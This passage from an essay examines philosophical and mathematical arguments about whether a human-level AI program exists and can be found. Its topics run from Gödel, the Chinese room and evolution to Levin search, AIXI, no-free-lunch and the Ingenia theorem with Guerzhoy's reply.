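One way to reject premise 2 is to hold that the mind has a non-physical part that acts on the brain. A program that reproduced the physics of neurons would then leave out one of the causes of human behaviour. Chalmers called this perhaps the most important remaining form of resistance. He has some sympathy for the view that consciousness is not physical, but the objection also requires that the non-physical part substantially affect behaviour and that nobody can emulate its effect. He found little evidence for either claim, though he did not consider the matter entirely settled.

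A dualist who thinks that consciousness merely accompanies the brain's activity can accept the argument, because on that view physical processes are enough to explain what people write, say and solve.

### Gödel's theorem and mathematical insight

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that mathematics shows that people are not machines. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument in two books. It concerns formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. A program that proves theorems corresponds to a formal system. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation.

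In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed how to construct, for any formal system F that contains enough arithmetic, a sentence G that amounts to "F does not prove G". If F proved G, it could also verify that proof and so prove G false, which would be a contradiction. So if F is consistent, it cannot prove G, and G is true because that is what it states.

Lucas's argument uses this result as follows:

1. Suppose that some program can do all the mathematics that a certain person can do. It corresponds to a formal system F.
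2. F has a Gödel sentence G, which it cannot prove if it is consistent.
3. The person can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
4. The person can therefore do some mathematics that the program cannot, which contradicts the supposition.
5. The same goes for every program, so no program can match the person.

The weak point is step 3. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove this conditional too. To drop the "if", the person must know that F is consistent. But F is supposed to capture all of that person's mathematical reasoning, so they must know that their own reasoning is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, if F is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency. Lucas therefore cannot assume that the person knows F is consistent without already assuming that the person surpasses F.

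People have poor grounds for claiming that their own reasoning is consistent. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, spent years building a system for arithmetic on principles that seemed evident to him, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it. Also, a formal system F that captured one person's reasoning would presumably be far too long to survey, so that person could be equivalent to F without ever being able to recognise F's Gödel sentence as the Gödel sentence of their own reasoning.

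Penrose granted that mathematicians make mistakes, and based his case on the conclusions they regard as unassailable after careful checking. He thought they could know that this core of their reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths. Chalmers pointed out in a 1995 review that this assumption leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not the reasoner is a machine. Consider the sentence "I will never accept this sentence by unassailable reasoning". Suppose I know that whatever I accept by such reasoning is true. If I accepted the sentence that way, it would be true, and so I would not have accepted it. I therefore never accept it that way, which makes it true. But I have just established it by unassailable reasoning, so I do accept it, which is a contradiction.

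Simon adds that even if people had an uncomputable ability to recognise Gödel sentences every time, the abilities they use to cope with the world might still be computable. Programs have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove, but this does not refute Lucas, who claimed only that each program cannot prove some truth that people can see.

No other theorem has proved what Lucas tried to prove with Gödel's. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, collected more than forty results and conjectures about what AI cannot do. These limit what a system can prove, predict, learn or control, but none rules out a machine as capable as a person. The absence of such a result is limited evidence, because Brcic and Yampolskiy assumed from the start that intelligent behaviour is computable. Rapaport looked specifically for arguments against that assumption and found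 none that mathematicians accept as they accept Turing's proof about halting.

### Quantum processes in neurons

Penrose took the Gödel argument to show that the brain uses physics that no program can simulate. Ordinary quantum mechanics does not qualify, because a Turing machine can simulate it, though often extremely slowly, and a quantum computer can compute only what a Turing machine can. Penrose therefore turned to quantum measurement, which nobody yet understands. A quantum system can be in a superposition, a combination of several states, but a measurement always finds one of them. He proposed that a superposition collapses to one of its states by itself once the gravitational difference between them is large enough, and that no algorithm determines which state results.

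The anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggested that this could happen in the microtubules of the brain's neurons. Microtubules are thin protein tubes, also found in other cells, that support the cell and serve as tracks for moving material around it. In the 1990s Penrose and Hameroff proposed that the proteins in these tubes enter joint superpositions, and that the collapse of these superpositions influences when neurons fire and produces moments of consciousness.

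The usual objection is that the brain is too warm and wet for superpositions to last. Collisions with surrounding molecules destroy them, and the physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that a superposition in a microtubule would survive for at most about 10⁻¹³ seconds. A neuron takes about a thousandth of a second to fire, which is ten billion times as long. Hameroff and colleagues replied that Tegmark had modelled their proposal incorrectly, and they calculated much longer times.

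Even with longer times, Penrose and Hameroff's proposal would still require the collapses to be uncomputable, to affect which neurons fire, and to help people reason by doing so. Experiments that find quantum effects in microtubules do not establish any of this. The main reason for expecting uncomputable physics in the brain was the Gödel argument, so the proposal loses much of its support if that argument fails.

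Chalmers had a quicker reply to Lucas and Penrose. If the brain relies on special quantum processes, engineers might build artificial systems that use the same processes. He gave the same answer when Selmer Bringsjord later argued that humans exceed the power of Turing machines and AI cannot. The reply works for Chalmers because his definition of AI does not require a computer, but it does not help Bostrom. Solving the software problem requires a program, and no program could make an ordinary computer perform uncomputable physics. If Penrose were right, Chalmers's conclusion could be true while Bostrom's was false. A defence of Bostrom must therefore show that the objection itself fails, as it seems to.

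Hubert Dreyfus argued that people do not think by applying rules to symbols. Chalmers replied that the brain may still be a mechanical system of another kind, such as a neural network. Ordinary computers run artificial neural networks, so this reply defends the claim that a program for thought exists, though perhaps not one that anybody could write by hand.

### Minds as complex systems

The most ambitious recent denial comes from Landgrebe and Smith (2025), who argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that artificial intelligence equal to a human's is impossible for mathematical reasons. They say that human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and central nervous system, and that nobody can model such a system mathematically in a way that lets it operate inside a computer. This second edition keeps the core argument of the first, published in 2022.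 According to the book's website, it also applies the argument to large language models and adds a chapter on the limits of physics.

They use "complex system" to mean something more specific than a complicated system. Simon lists seven properties that they attribute to complex systems, including gaining and losing parts, drawing energy from outside, depending on their surroundings and magnifying small differences. Smith (2024), in *LLMs and practical knowledge*, gives as examples every organism, every family, the New York Stock Exchange and the Chernobyl power station after the power surge of 26 April 1986. Smith does not count the solar system, a car or the Chernobyl station in normal operation as complex systems.

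Smith also argues that training on data cannot solve the problem. A statistical model works only if its training data are representative of what the system will do later. A complex system has no regular distribution of behaviour, so nobody can collect representative data about it. Smith counts every human conversation as a complex system for this reason.

Rapaport's *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023) replies to the first edition of Landgrebe and Smith's book, and it still applies because their core argument has not changed. He points out that the claim that people "cannot" model complex systems may mean either that no mathematical method known today will do it or that no possible method could. Landgrebe and Smith assert the second but, in Rapaport's view, give evidence only for the first. They compare their result to Turing's on the halting problem, but unlike Turing,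 they do not derive a contradiction from the assumption that a solution exists.

They considered whether new mathematics might help, but argued that this would take a revolution greater than the invention of calculus, and cited leading physicists who thought such a revolution impossible. Rapaport called this an appeal to authority, and observed that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus either.

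Rapaport also thinks Landgrebe and Smith demand too much accuracy, since every model leaves things out and people themselves act on incomplete models of the world. This is a little unfair, because the definition of an "adequate" model that Simon quotes from them allows any error that does not matter for the purpose. But then they have to show that the errors would matter. Rapaport quotes their claim that approximations of a complex system "will deviate exponentially from reality". This is true of any chaotic system, so predicting a particular brain far ahead is hopeless. But the simulation need not stop thinking when it deviates, just as a brain does not stop thinking when noise changes its course.

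Simon finds a similar ambiguity in their claim that people cope with complex systems but computers could not. If coping means doing as well as someone with accurate models of those systems, people do not cope, since they cannot reliably beat the stock market or forecast the weather a month ahead. If it means anything less, a computer may not need accurate models to do it.

Landgrebe and Smith also argue deductively that a program is always a process in a simple, predictable kind of system and so can only model systems of that kind. Simon answers with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. The rule is simple, but finding out what a pattern will do generally requires running it. Computers can therefore carry out processes that their programmers cannot predict. AlphaZero is a more practical example, since the people who trained it could not have predicted its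 moves.

Smith's own account of what AI can do also counts against the argument. Smith lists producing and interpreting language among the few intellectual tasks in which machines have already shown the capacity he was looking for. If conversation is a complex system and machines can still use language, the lack of representative data does not prevent them from doing so. Smith thinks tasks such as resolving a dispute or managing a company will remain out of reach because they depend on practical knowledge that nobody can put into words. But nobody wrote down AlphaZero's judgement of chess positions as rules either, and a person's practical knowledge presumably has some physical form in the brain, which is all the argument from brains requires.

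Landgrebe and Smith's argument is stronger as a claim about finding the program. Engineers may fail to write down a model of the brain, or to gather the data that would specify one. That would rule out some ways of finding the program, but it would not show that no such program exists.

Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, argues only that current kinds of generative models cannot reach general intelligence, because people still choose the problems, the training data and the network design. He grants that future inventions may make general intelligence achievable. But one of his reasons is his claim that no step-by-step procedure can solve "insight problems", which require a new way of looking at the question. If this were correct, the limit would apply to more than current generative models.

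Roitblat's example is the problem of whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard when two opposite corners are removed. Trying every arrangement would take a very long time. The insight is that each domino covers one square of each colour, but the missing corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other remain and the dominoes cannot cover them. Nobody has a recipe that guarantees such insights. But a person reaches one through a sequence of events in the brain, and if a program can compute those events, it can reach the insight in the same way.

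### Behaviour without understanding

John Searle's Chinese room, from 1980, is the most famous argument against thinking machines. Searle imagined himself locked in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, which he cannot read. He follows the rules to choose which symbols to pass back, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He still understands no Chinese, and a computer running the same program would have nothing that he lacks. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough to produce understanding.

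Many philosophers reply that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rules and paper. The software problem doesn't depend on who is right, because it is defined only in terms of performance, and Searle grants that the program answers as well as a person. Chalmers responds to Searle in the same way, measuring intelligence wholly by behaviour. He adds that systems with apparently superintelligent output would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. An argument that a machine without understanding would eventually give worse answers would be relevant to the problem, but Searle assumes the opposite in his thought experiment.

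Searle objected to the idea that the program alone makes the mind, but he did not think that minds are outside physics. Rapaport quotes him as calling human bodies, with their brains, machines.

A behavioural definition does make it harder to tell whether a given program qualifies. Roitblat points out that a system can pass a test by a method that works only for that test, so passing does not show how general the method is. Because the definition covers unfamiliar tasks as well as familiar ones, no short examination can settle whether a program meets it.

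Ned Block raised a related worry in 1981 by describing a machine that has no thoughts. It stores a sensible reply to everything that anyone could type in a conversation of limited length, and looks up the next one. Block took this to show that intelligent behaviour is not enough for intelligence. For the software problem, the example shows how little is needed for a program with the right behaviour to exist. There are finitely many possible conversations of limited length, so the table of replies exists as a mathematical object, and so does a program that consults it. This would be true even if human replies came from an immaterial soul or from uncomputable physics.

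The same reasoning extends to a whole lifetime, if people can distinguish only finitely many inputs in that time. But with an alphabet of 30 characters there are about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ possible texts of a thousand characters, so nobody could build such a table. Lucas, Penrose and the dualists could therefore show at most that every program as capable as a person is too large to run. The argument from human brains is valuable because a brain is much smaller than Block's table, and a program may be able to copy it with reasonable computing resources.

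## What evolution and mathematics say about finding the program

Even if a program of manageable size can think as well as a person, people still have to find it among a vast number of programs that can't. The main reason for optimism is that natural selection, which has no foresight, produced the human brain. Mathematicians have proved several theorems about searching for programs and learning from data. Some cognitive scientists think they have proved that people cannot find such a program in any realistic time.

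### The argument from evolution

Chalmers argued that evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical, non-miraculous means, and that if evolution can do this, people can probably produce human-level AI before long. Moravec had argued much the same in 1976, citing the flight of birds, bats and insects as a parallel.

*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) distinguishes two ways to support the second premise. One is to treat evolution's success as a sign that the problem is not extremely difficult, and to trust engineers to solve it by whatever method they like. This requires separate evidence that engineers are good at such problems, and somebody with enough of that evidence would not need the argument from evolution. The other is to run an artificial version of natural selection on fast computers until it produces intelligence, which requires enough computing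 power. Either way, the argument fails if human intelligence evolved by an extraordinary fluke.

### Why observers always see a success

Perhaps a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life develop human-level intelligence. Or perhaps workable designs are so rare that only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does. In both cases, everyone who can ask how hard it is for intelligence to evolve lives on a planet where it did. The fact that it evolved on Earth may therefore be no evidence of how hard it was. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect.

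Philosophers dispute how people should reason from their own existence, and the answer determines how badly the effect damages the argument. Suppose that ten people are created if a fair coin lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You are one of these people, and you discover that you are in one of the first ten rooms. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were a random sample from all observers in some suitable class. You were certain to be in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but had only a 1 per cent chance of it if the coin landed tails, so heads is now a hundred times as likely as tails. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence also favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. Tails would have created a hundred times as many people, which exactly cancels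 the evidence from your room number, so heads and tails are equally likely.

If we use the Self-Sampling Assumption alone, we cannot infer from the mere fact that people evolved whether intelligence is easy or hard to evolve. If we add the Self-Indication Assumption, somebody who began by thinking easy and hard evolution equally likely should consider easy evolution 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely, because it would produce that many times more observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom point out that, on this reasoning, somebody whose other evidence favoured hard evolution by a trillion trillion to one should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that evolution was not hard. The same assumption makes people certain that infinitely many observers like them exist, provided they gave the idea any chance above zero to begin with. It seems unwise to rest a forecast about AI on a principle that settles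 a biological question with almost no biological evidence, so the details of Earth's history matter.

### Clever animals and hard steps

The selection effect guarantees that everything necessary for human intelligence evolved at least once among our ancestors, but not that any of it evolved twice. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since developed large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Crows and elephants, whose lines separated from ours about 300 million and 100 million years ago, also became clever independently. A crow named Betty, without any training in the task, bent a straight piece of wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. It therefore seems that getting from a primitive nervous system to a clever animal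 did not take extraordinary luck on Earth.

This evidence has gaps. The wormlike ancestor already had neurons, and it may have had some obscure feature that made later intelligence possible. Eyes, for example, evolved in many separate lineages, but all use opsins, proteins that their common ancestor already had. Octopus and crow brains might also work in ways that could not scale to human-level intelligence. Only humans have reached that level. Perhaps the last step is very hard, or perhaps the first species to take it stops others from following, as humans may have done by driving their closest relatives to extinction.

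The timing of intelligence provides another line of evidence. Intelligence appeared when the Earth was about 4.5 billion years old, and the Sun will make the planet uninhabitable in roughly another billion years. The physicist Brandon Carter argued that nothing connects the pace of evolution to the lifetime of a star, so intelligence should typically take either much less time than the Sun allows or much more. If it typically took much less, it would probably have appeared early in the Earth's history. Carter concluded that it typically takes much more, and that most planets like the Earth never produce it.

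The same reasoning that seems to weaken the argument from evolution also limits how many improbable steps there were. The economist Robin Hanson compared evolution to people trying to pick five locks by trial and error within an hour, where we hear only from those who succeed. On average the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours to open. Among those who succeed, the three hardest locks all take about the same time, because anyone who spent ten hours on one of them failed. The time left over at the end is, on average, about as long as the time spent on each hard lock.

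The Earth had about a fifth of its habitable period left when intelligence appeared, which suggests that there were only a few hard steps. The chance of completing n hard steps in a time t is proportional to tⁿ, so of the planets that complete all n steps, a fraction 0.8ⁿ do so in the first 80 per cent of their habitable period. That fraction is 21 per cent for seven steps and about two in ten billion for a hundred. Under this model, it is also very unlikely that more than one hard step occurred in the six million years since the human and chimpanzee lines separated.

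But the model limits the number of hard steps, not their difficulty. If one of the locks took a million years to open on average, the people who succeeded would still report opening it in about a quarter of an hour. So a single step could have been arbitrarily improbable. This matters a great deal to AI researchers if the step was something about neurons or the human brain, but not if it was the origin of life, since they can use computers. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the evidence rules out many of the ways in which evolving intelligence might have been hard and gives the argument perhaps moderate support, which seems about right.

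### The cost of running evolution again

Shulman and Bostrom also estimated how much computation it would take to repeat the process on a computer. They counted only nervous systems, ignoring the evolution of cells and metabolism. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, 10⁵, which is a generous estimate, insects have 10²⁴ neurons in total. Allowing another factor of ten for all other animals brings the total to 10²⁵. To simulate a billion years of evolution in one year, a computer would have to run all these neurons a billion times faster than real time.

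The total depends on how much detail the simulation of a neuron needs. Shulman and Bostrom considered models that use from about one operation a second for each neuron, by lumping many neurons together, to about 10¹⁰. They put the total between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s, although the inputs they list give 10³⁴ at the lower end. Colossus 2 performs a little under 10²¹ low-precision operations a second on the assumptions used earlier, so it would be more than ten trillion times too slow even for the 10³⁴ figure. When Shulman and Bostrom wrote, ordinary computers were taking about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful. A century at that rate would have raised the speed of the fastest supercomputer of the time from 10¹⁶ FLOP/s to about 10³¹.

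An engineer could avoid much of evolution's waste. Much of natural selection acts on traits such as immune systems, and the same lethal mutations keep recurring. Selection also often works against intelligence, because a bigger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature. An engineer could select for reasoning alone, using progressively harder tests. Shulman and Bostrom thought such improvements might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and found no good way to tell which. But their estimate leaves out the computation for simulating bodies and an environment, which nature already had. They doubted that the savings would be enough.

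This counts against copying evolution, but engineers have other methods. Evolution makes random changes and keeps those that help, whereas backpropagation calculates in advance which changes to a network will help. A leading training run of 2026 performs roughly 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations. Repeating evolution for a year at 10³⁴ operations a second would take about a thousand trillion times as many. Whatever abilities such a network has, people found its parameters with a search that took far less computation than the one that produced the brain. This supports the looser version of the argument, in which evolution shows only that the problem is not too hard and engineers solve it their own way.

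### Searching through every program

Some methods of finding programs need no insight. In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin described one that works on any problem whose solutions a computer can check. It runs every possible program side by side and halves a program's share of the running time for each extra bit of its length. The search stops when a program prints an answer that passes the check. If a program of *l* bits can solve the problem in *t* steps, Levin's search solves it in about 2ˡ × *t* steps.

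The factor 2ˡ depends only on the length of the program, not the size of the problem, so as problems grow, no other method can beat Levin's by more than a constant factor. But the constant can be enormous. A program of 1,000 bits takes up as much memory as a sentence of 125 characters, and 2¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰¹. Even if the program finished in a single step, a computer that performed 10²¹ operations a second would need about 10²⁸⁰ seconds to find it. In a year, that computer could reach programs of about 94 bits, or just under twelve characters, and one a million times as fast could reach only twenty bits further.

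Researchers have made such searches more practical by letting them reuse programs that solved earlier problems. In *The New AI*, Jürgen Schmidhuber reported the first general system to learn to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, for any number of disks. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, but a very short program can generate all of them, so the puzzle suits this kind of search unusually well.

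Levin's method also needs a way to check the answer. No short test can establish human-level intelligence, so even someone with an infinitely fast computer would first have to devise an adequate test.

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), Marcus Hutter directly defines an ideal agent, called AIXI, which receives observations and rewards and chooses actions. Before each action, it considers every program that could have generated its observations so far. It gives each program a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, so simpler explanations count for more. Then it takes the action with the highest expected reward. Hutter argues that no unbiased agent could be more intelligent.

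No computer can run AIXI, because running it would require determining which programs never produce any output, which amounts to solving the halting problem. Hutter designed a computable version called AIXItl. It does better than any other agent whose program has at most *l* bits and takes at most *t* steps, but it needs a computing time of about *t* × 2ˡ, the same exponential growth as in Levin's search. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) calls AIXItl "completely unrealistic to compute" and recommends searches that work well for the particular goals and environments an agent will meet. Designing such a search requires either some knowledge of those environments or a method that can discover it with little computation.

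### Powerful predictors must be complex

AIXI's definition is short, so one might hope that a short and practical recipe for intelligence also exists. In 2006 Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, examined a simple version of this idea in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*. Legg considered programs that, given unlimited time, memory and data, predict the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s. A predictor learns a sequence if, from some point onwards, it is always right. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that prints it.

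Every predictor fails on some sequence that is hardly more complex than the predictor itself. For any predictor P, we can write a program that computes P's next prediction, prints the opposite, and repeats this forever. P will mispredict every term of this sequence. The program consists of P and a few extra instructions, so its output is barely more complex than P. A predictor that can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to a billion bits must therefore have a complexity of about a billion bits or more.

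Legg also showed that, beyond some level of complexity, nobody can prove that a predictor is this powerful. Suppose mathematicians could prove that some particular predictor learns every sequence with a complexity of up to a billion bits. A program perhaps only a few thousand bits long could then go through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first one that establishes this for some predictor, and print that predictor. But the predictor must have a complexity of about a billion bits, so no program that short can print it. This is a contradiction, so no such proof exists, even though the predictors do.

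Neither result shows that the learning rules for a human-level machine must be complicated. A person also fails to learn some sequence about as complex as that person's brain, but manages well enough without learning it. Legg points out that simple predictors can learn some extremely complex sequences. For example, a short program that looks for repetition will learn to continue any repeating string, however long and random the repeated part is. Legg's theorems do not address how much of the real world has regularities that a simple program can learn, which remains an open question.

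### Rice's theorem and no free lunch

Two other theorems often come up in arguments about the limits of AI. One is Rice's theorem, which Brcic and Yampolskiy describe as an extension of Turing's result about halting to other properties of programs. For any property of a program's behaviour, such as always giving a correct answer, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has that property, unless all programs have it or none do.

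Suppose, for example, that a checker could determine whether any given program has human-level intelligence. For any program Q, we could write a new program that runs Q and then, if Q stops, behaves like a program known to have human-level intelligence. The new program has human-level intelligence only if Q stops. The checker could therefore determine whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

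The theorem rules out a checker that works on all programs, but people can still prove things about particular ones. For example, they can prove that a program using the binary rule plays Nim perfectly, and engineers can write programs that are easy to check. The theorem also does not apply to behaviour within a time limit, since running a program for a billion steps shows what it does in those steps. It implies that no universal procedure can certify an intelligent program, but does not settle whether people can find one.

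David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorems concern learning from examples. Suppose an unknown rule labels each of four pictures 0 or 1, and a learner has seen three of the labels. Of the sixteen possible rules, two match those three labels, and they disagree about the fourth. If all sixteen rules are equally likely, every way of guessing the fourth label is right half the time. The theorems show more generally that all learning methods perform equally well on average when every possible problem is equally likely.

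The theorem shows that a learner needs an inductive bias, a built-in preference for certain rules over others. It does not show that all learners are equally good in practice, because some problems arise more often than others. Almost all possible ways to label a million photographs have no pattern, and nobody has any reason to learn them. The theorem also applies to human brains, yet people learn a great deal. Brcic and Yampolskiy note that some methods do better than others when the problems have more structure.

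### The Ingenia theorem

The most direct mathematical challenge to finding the program comes from van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They say they have proved that learning such a program from data is intractable. They accept that human thought is a form of computation, so they agree that a suitable program exists, and their proof allows that it could run fast.

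The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect as many examples as she likes of what people do in different situations. The data contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. Her finished program must fit into a memory of K bits. In each situation, it must choose a human-like behaviour, meaning one that a person might show, slightly more often than random choice would. If 10 out of 100 possible behaviours are human-like, for example, choosing one of them 11 per cent of the time could be enough. Her method is also allowed to fail on most attempts.

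More precisely, let *n* be the number of bits needed to describe a situation. Both the program's advantage over chance and the method's probability of success may shrink as *n* grows, but no faster than one divided by some fixed power of *n*. Van Rooij and colleagues call this task AI-by-Learning. According to their "Ingenia theorem", no method can perform it in time that grows only as a fixed power of *n*.

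They prove it by showing that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would also solve a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. In that problem, somebody supplies examples, each a string of bits labelled 0 or 1, and promises that either a fast program of at most *k* bits predicts every label correctly, or no such program does noticeably better than random guessing. The task is to decide which is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard, so a fast way to solve it would give a fast way to solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe this is impossible, though nobody has proved it.

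Dr Ingenia's method would solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Give the method some of the labelled examples, and let it produce a program.
2. Test the program on fresh examples and count how often it is right.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program does noticeably better than chance, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

If the method is fast, so is the whole procedure. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no fast method exists.

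In their view, any AI system that people build in the next few decades will therefore be at best a "decoy". It may seem human-like in casual tests, but it will behave quite differently from people in strict ones. Anyone who finds an AI very human-like, they write, is "not testing it critically enough". They say the same about substantial parts of the mind, such as language and perception. They also reject building a mind piece by piece, because a fast way to make the pieces and join them would be a fast way to make the whole.

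Van Rooij and colleagues are right that something can be possible in principle without being inevitable, or even achievable. This point doesn't depend on the theorem, since nobody has proved that the search for a human-level program will succeed.

### Guerzhoy's reply

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy thinks the proof does not establish what van Rooij and colleagues say it does. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), he points out that they describe Dr Ingenia's data as human behaviour, but nothing in the formal problem makes the data human. In the proof, a method that supposedly learns human behaviour gets examples from an arbitrary source. A method could fail on those examples and still learn human behaviour very well. The proof does show that no fast method can learn from every source of examples that a fast program could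 generate. Computer scientists had known roughly this since the 1980s.

Guerzhoy uses ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to illustrate the problem. The proof works just as well if ImageNet's labels replace human behaviour, and then seems to show that no fast method can learn to classify the photographs. But neural networks had learned to do this years earlier. The proof would also rule out learning the trivial task of telling whether a picture is, on average, darker than a medium grey.

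Logic puzzles are similar. Finding out whether a list of conditions can all be true together is NP-hard in general, but easy when each condition mentions only two things. A proof that the general problem is hard therefore does not show that a particular puzzle is hard. To prove their claim, van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases.

One possible answer, found in their paper, is that the theorem gives a lower bound on the real difficulty because Dr Ingenia has better conditions than any real engineer. Guerzhoy replies that they made her task easier in some ways, such as by giving her perfect data, but harder by requiring her method to cope with arbitrary sources. Van Rooij has also treated it as significant that the proof covers only sources that a fast program can sample, but this restriction excludes very little. Such a source can still produce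 gibberish that no person would utter, or the output of a cryptographic function designed to be unpredictable.

Guerzhoy's reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem. Van Rooij and Guest were still calling AI systems decoys that year. In a Radboud University news item about their article on psychology and AI, van Rooij said that researchers "can't rely on AI as if it's a cheat code".

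One might try to repair the proof by arguing that human behaviour includes some of the hard cases. People can follow algorithms, including ones that encrypt a message with a secret key, and no learner could predict the result from the message alone. Guerzhoy answers that people need pen and paper for long calculations, and that learning may become easier if the data include the intermediate steps. If the data leave out the key, learning is impossible, but a human observer couldn't predict the encrypted message either, so a machine does not need this ability to be as intelligent as a person.

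The theorem also has a different goal from the software problem, because Dr Ingenia has to reproduce what people do, whereas the software problem requires a machine that performs intellectual tasks about as well as they do. AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any person without seeing any human games. An AI system may well make different mistakes from people under strict tests, but it is not necessarily less capable. Systems that do imitate people easily meet the theorem's low standard. Language models predict the next word of human writing far better than chance, even after thousands of words of context.

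Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, uses evolution as a further objection. If producing beings with human-level language were intractable for any physical process, then something intractable would have happened on Earth. Either the common belief about NP-hard problems would be wrong, or an exponentially unlikely event would have happened here, perhaps hidden by an observation selection effect. Guerzhoy would sooner doubt the common belief. But neither conclusion is necessary if the particular problem that evolution solved was not one of the hard ones, as his earlier reply allows.

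Computational complexity theory studies how the resources needed to solve a family of problems grow with the size of the problems. A single fixed problem that has a solution always has a fast method, which is to print the solution. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that some program behaves like a person, so a method that ignored the data and printed that program would satisfy Dr Ingenia at once. But nobody knows which program to print, and theorems about families of problems don't measure how hard it is to find out.

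Theorems in complexity theory show that no fast method can learn everything, so any successful method must exploit something particular about the world or about people. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a forum post, therefore goes a little too far in concluding that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI. Convolutional networks, for instance, learn from photographs easily because their design suits natural images. Nobody has proved that researchers will, or won't, find a design that suits human thought equally well.

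A proof either way would need a mathematical definition of what is to be learned, and nobody can write down the distribution of human behaviour or of the tasks that people can perform. Guerzhoy repeatedly ran into this problem when he restated well-known arguments against language models in the terms of computer science. Many of them amounted to the claim that the models cannot learn human-level language from a feasible amount of data, and he found that even the arguments he could state precisely were far from proven. The optimists have no proof either. Guerzhoy thinks that if anybody ever builds a system with human-level language, it will probably be before anybody proves that such a system is possible.

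## Attempts to write high-level thought as explicit rules

Since no theorem settles whether people can find a human-level program, the best evidence comes from attempts to find one. The most direct method is to work out how people think and write it down as instructions. Researchers tried this for decades and produced strong chess programs and much useful software, but not general intelligence.

Artificial intelligence got its name from a plan for a summer workshop, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*. McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for ten people to work together for two months, based on the conjecture that learning and every other feature of intelligence can in principle be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They expected a significant advance that summer on at least one problem, such as getting machines to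 use language or form concepts. They wrote that computers might be too slow and small, but that the major obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have".

This conjecture is stronger than the claim that a suitable program exists, since someone could copy a brain without describing any feature of intelligence. It leaves open who would produce the description. The proposal listed networks of artificial neurons among its topics, but for most of the next thirty years the leading researchers tried to write the description themselves.

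### Turing's estimate of the work

Alan Turing had already estimated how long such a program would be. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) proposed the imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation. Turing said he would be surprised if playing it well needed more than 10⁹ binary digits of storage, at least against a blind opponent. That is half his figure for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so he reckoned that sixty workers could finish it in fifty years "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket".

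Turing's arithmetic is right if the workers never take a day off: 60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 is about 1.1 × 10⁹. With 250 working days a year, they would need about 67 years to write 10⁹ digits, rather than fifty. The figure of 10⁹ was a guess. Estimates of the brain's storage ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ digits, and Turing favoured the low end and thought that higher thinking used only a small part of it.

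Turing also assumed that the workers would always know what to write next. He wanted a faster method anyway, and suggested programming something like a child's mind and educating it.

### Skills that people cannot explain

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell." One of his examples was riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side must steer towards that side, and the turn must be four times as tight at half the speed. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and learning it does not help a beginner stay upright. A programmer who interviewed expert cyclists would therefore be unlikely to hear it. A physicist can work out the rule for cycling, but nobody has found a short rule for telling faces apart, which almost everyone can do.

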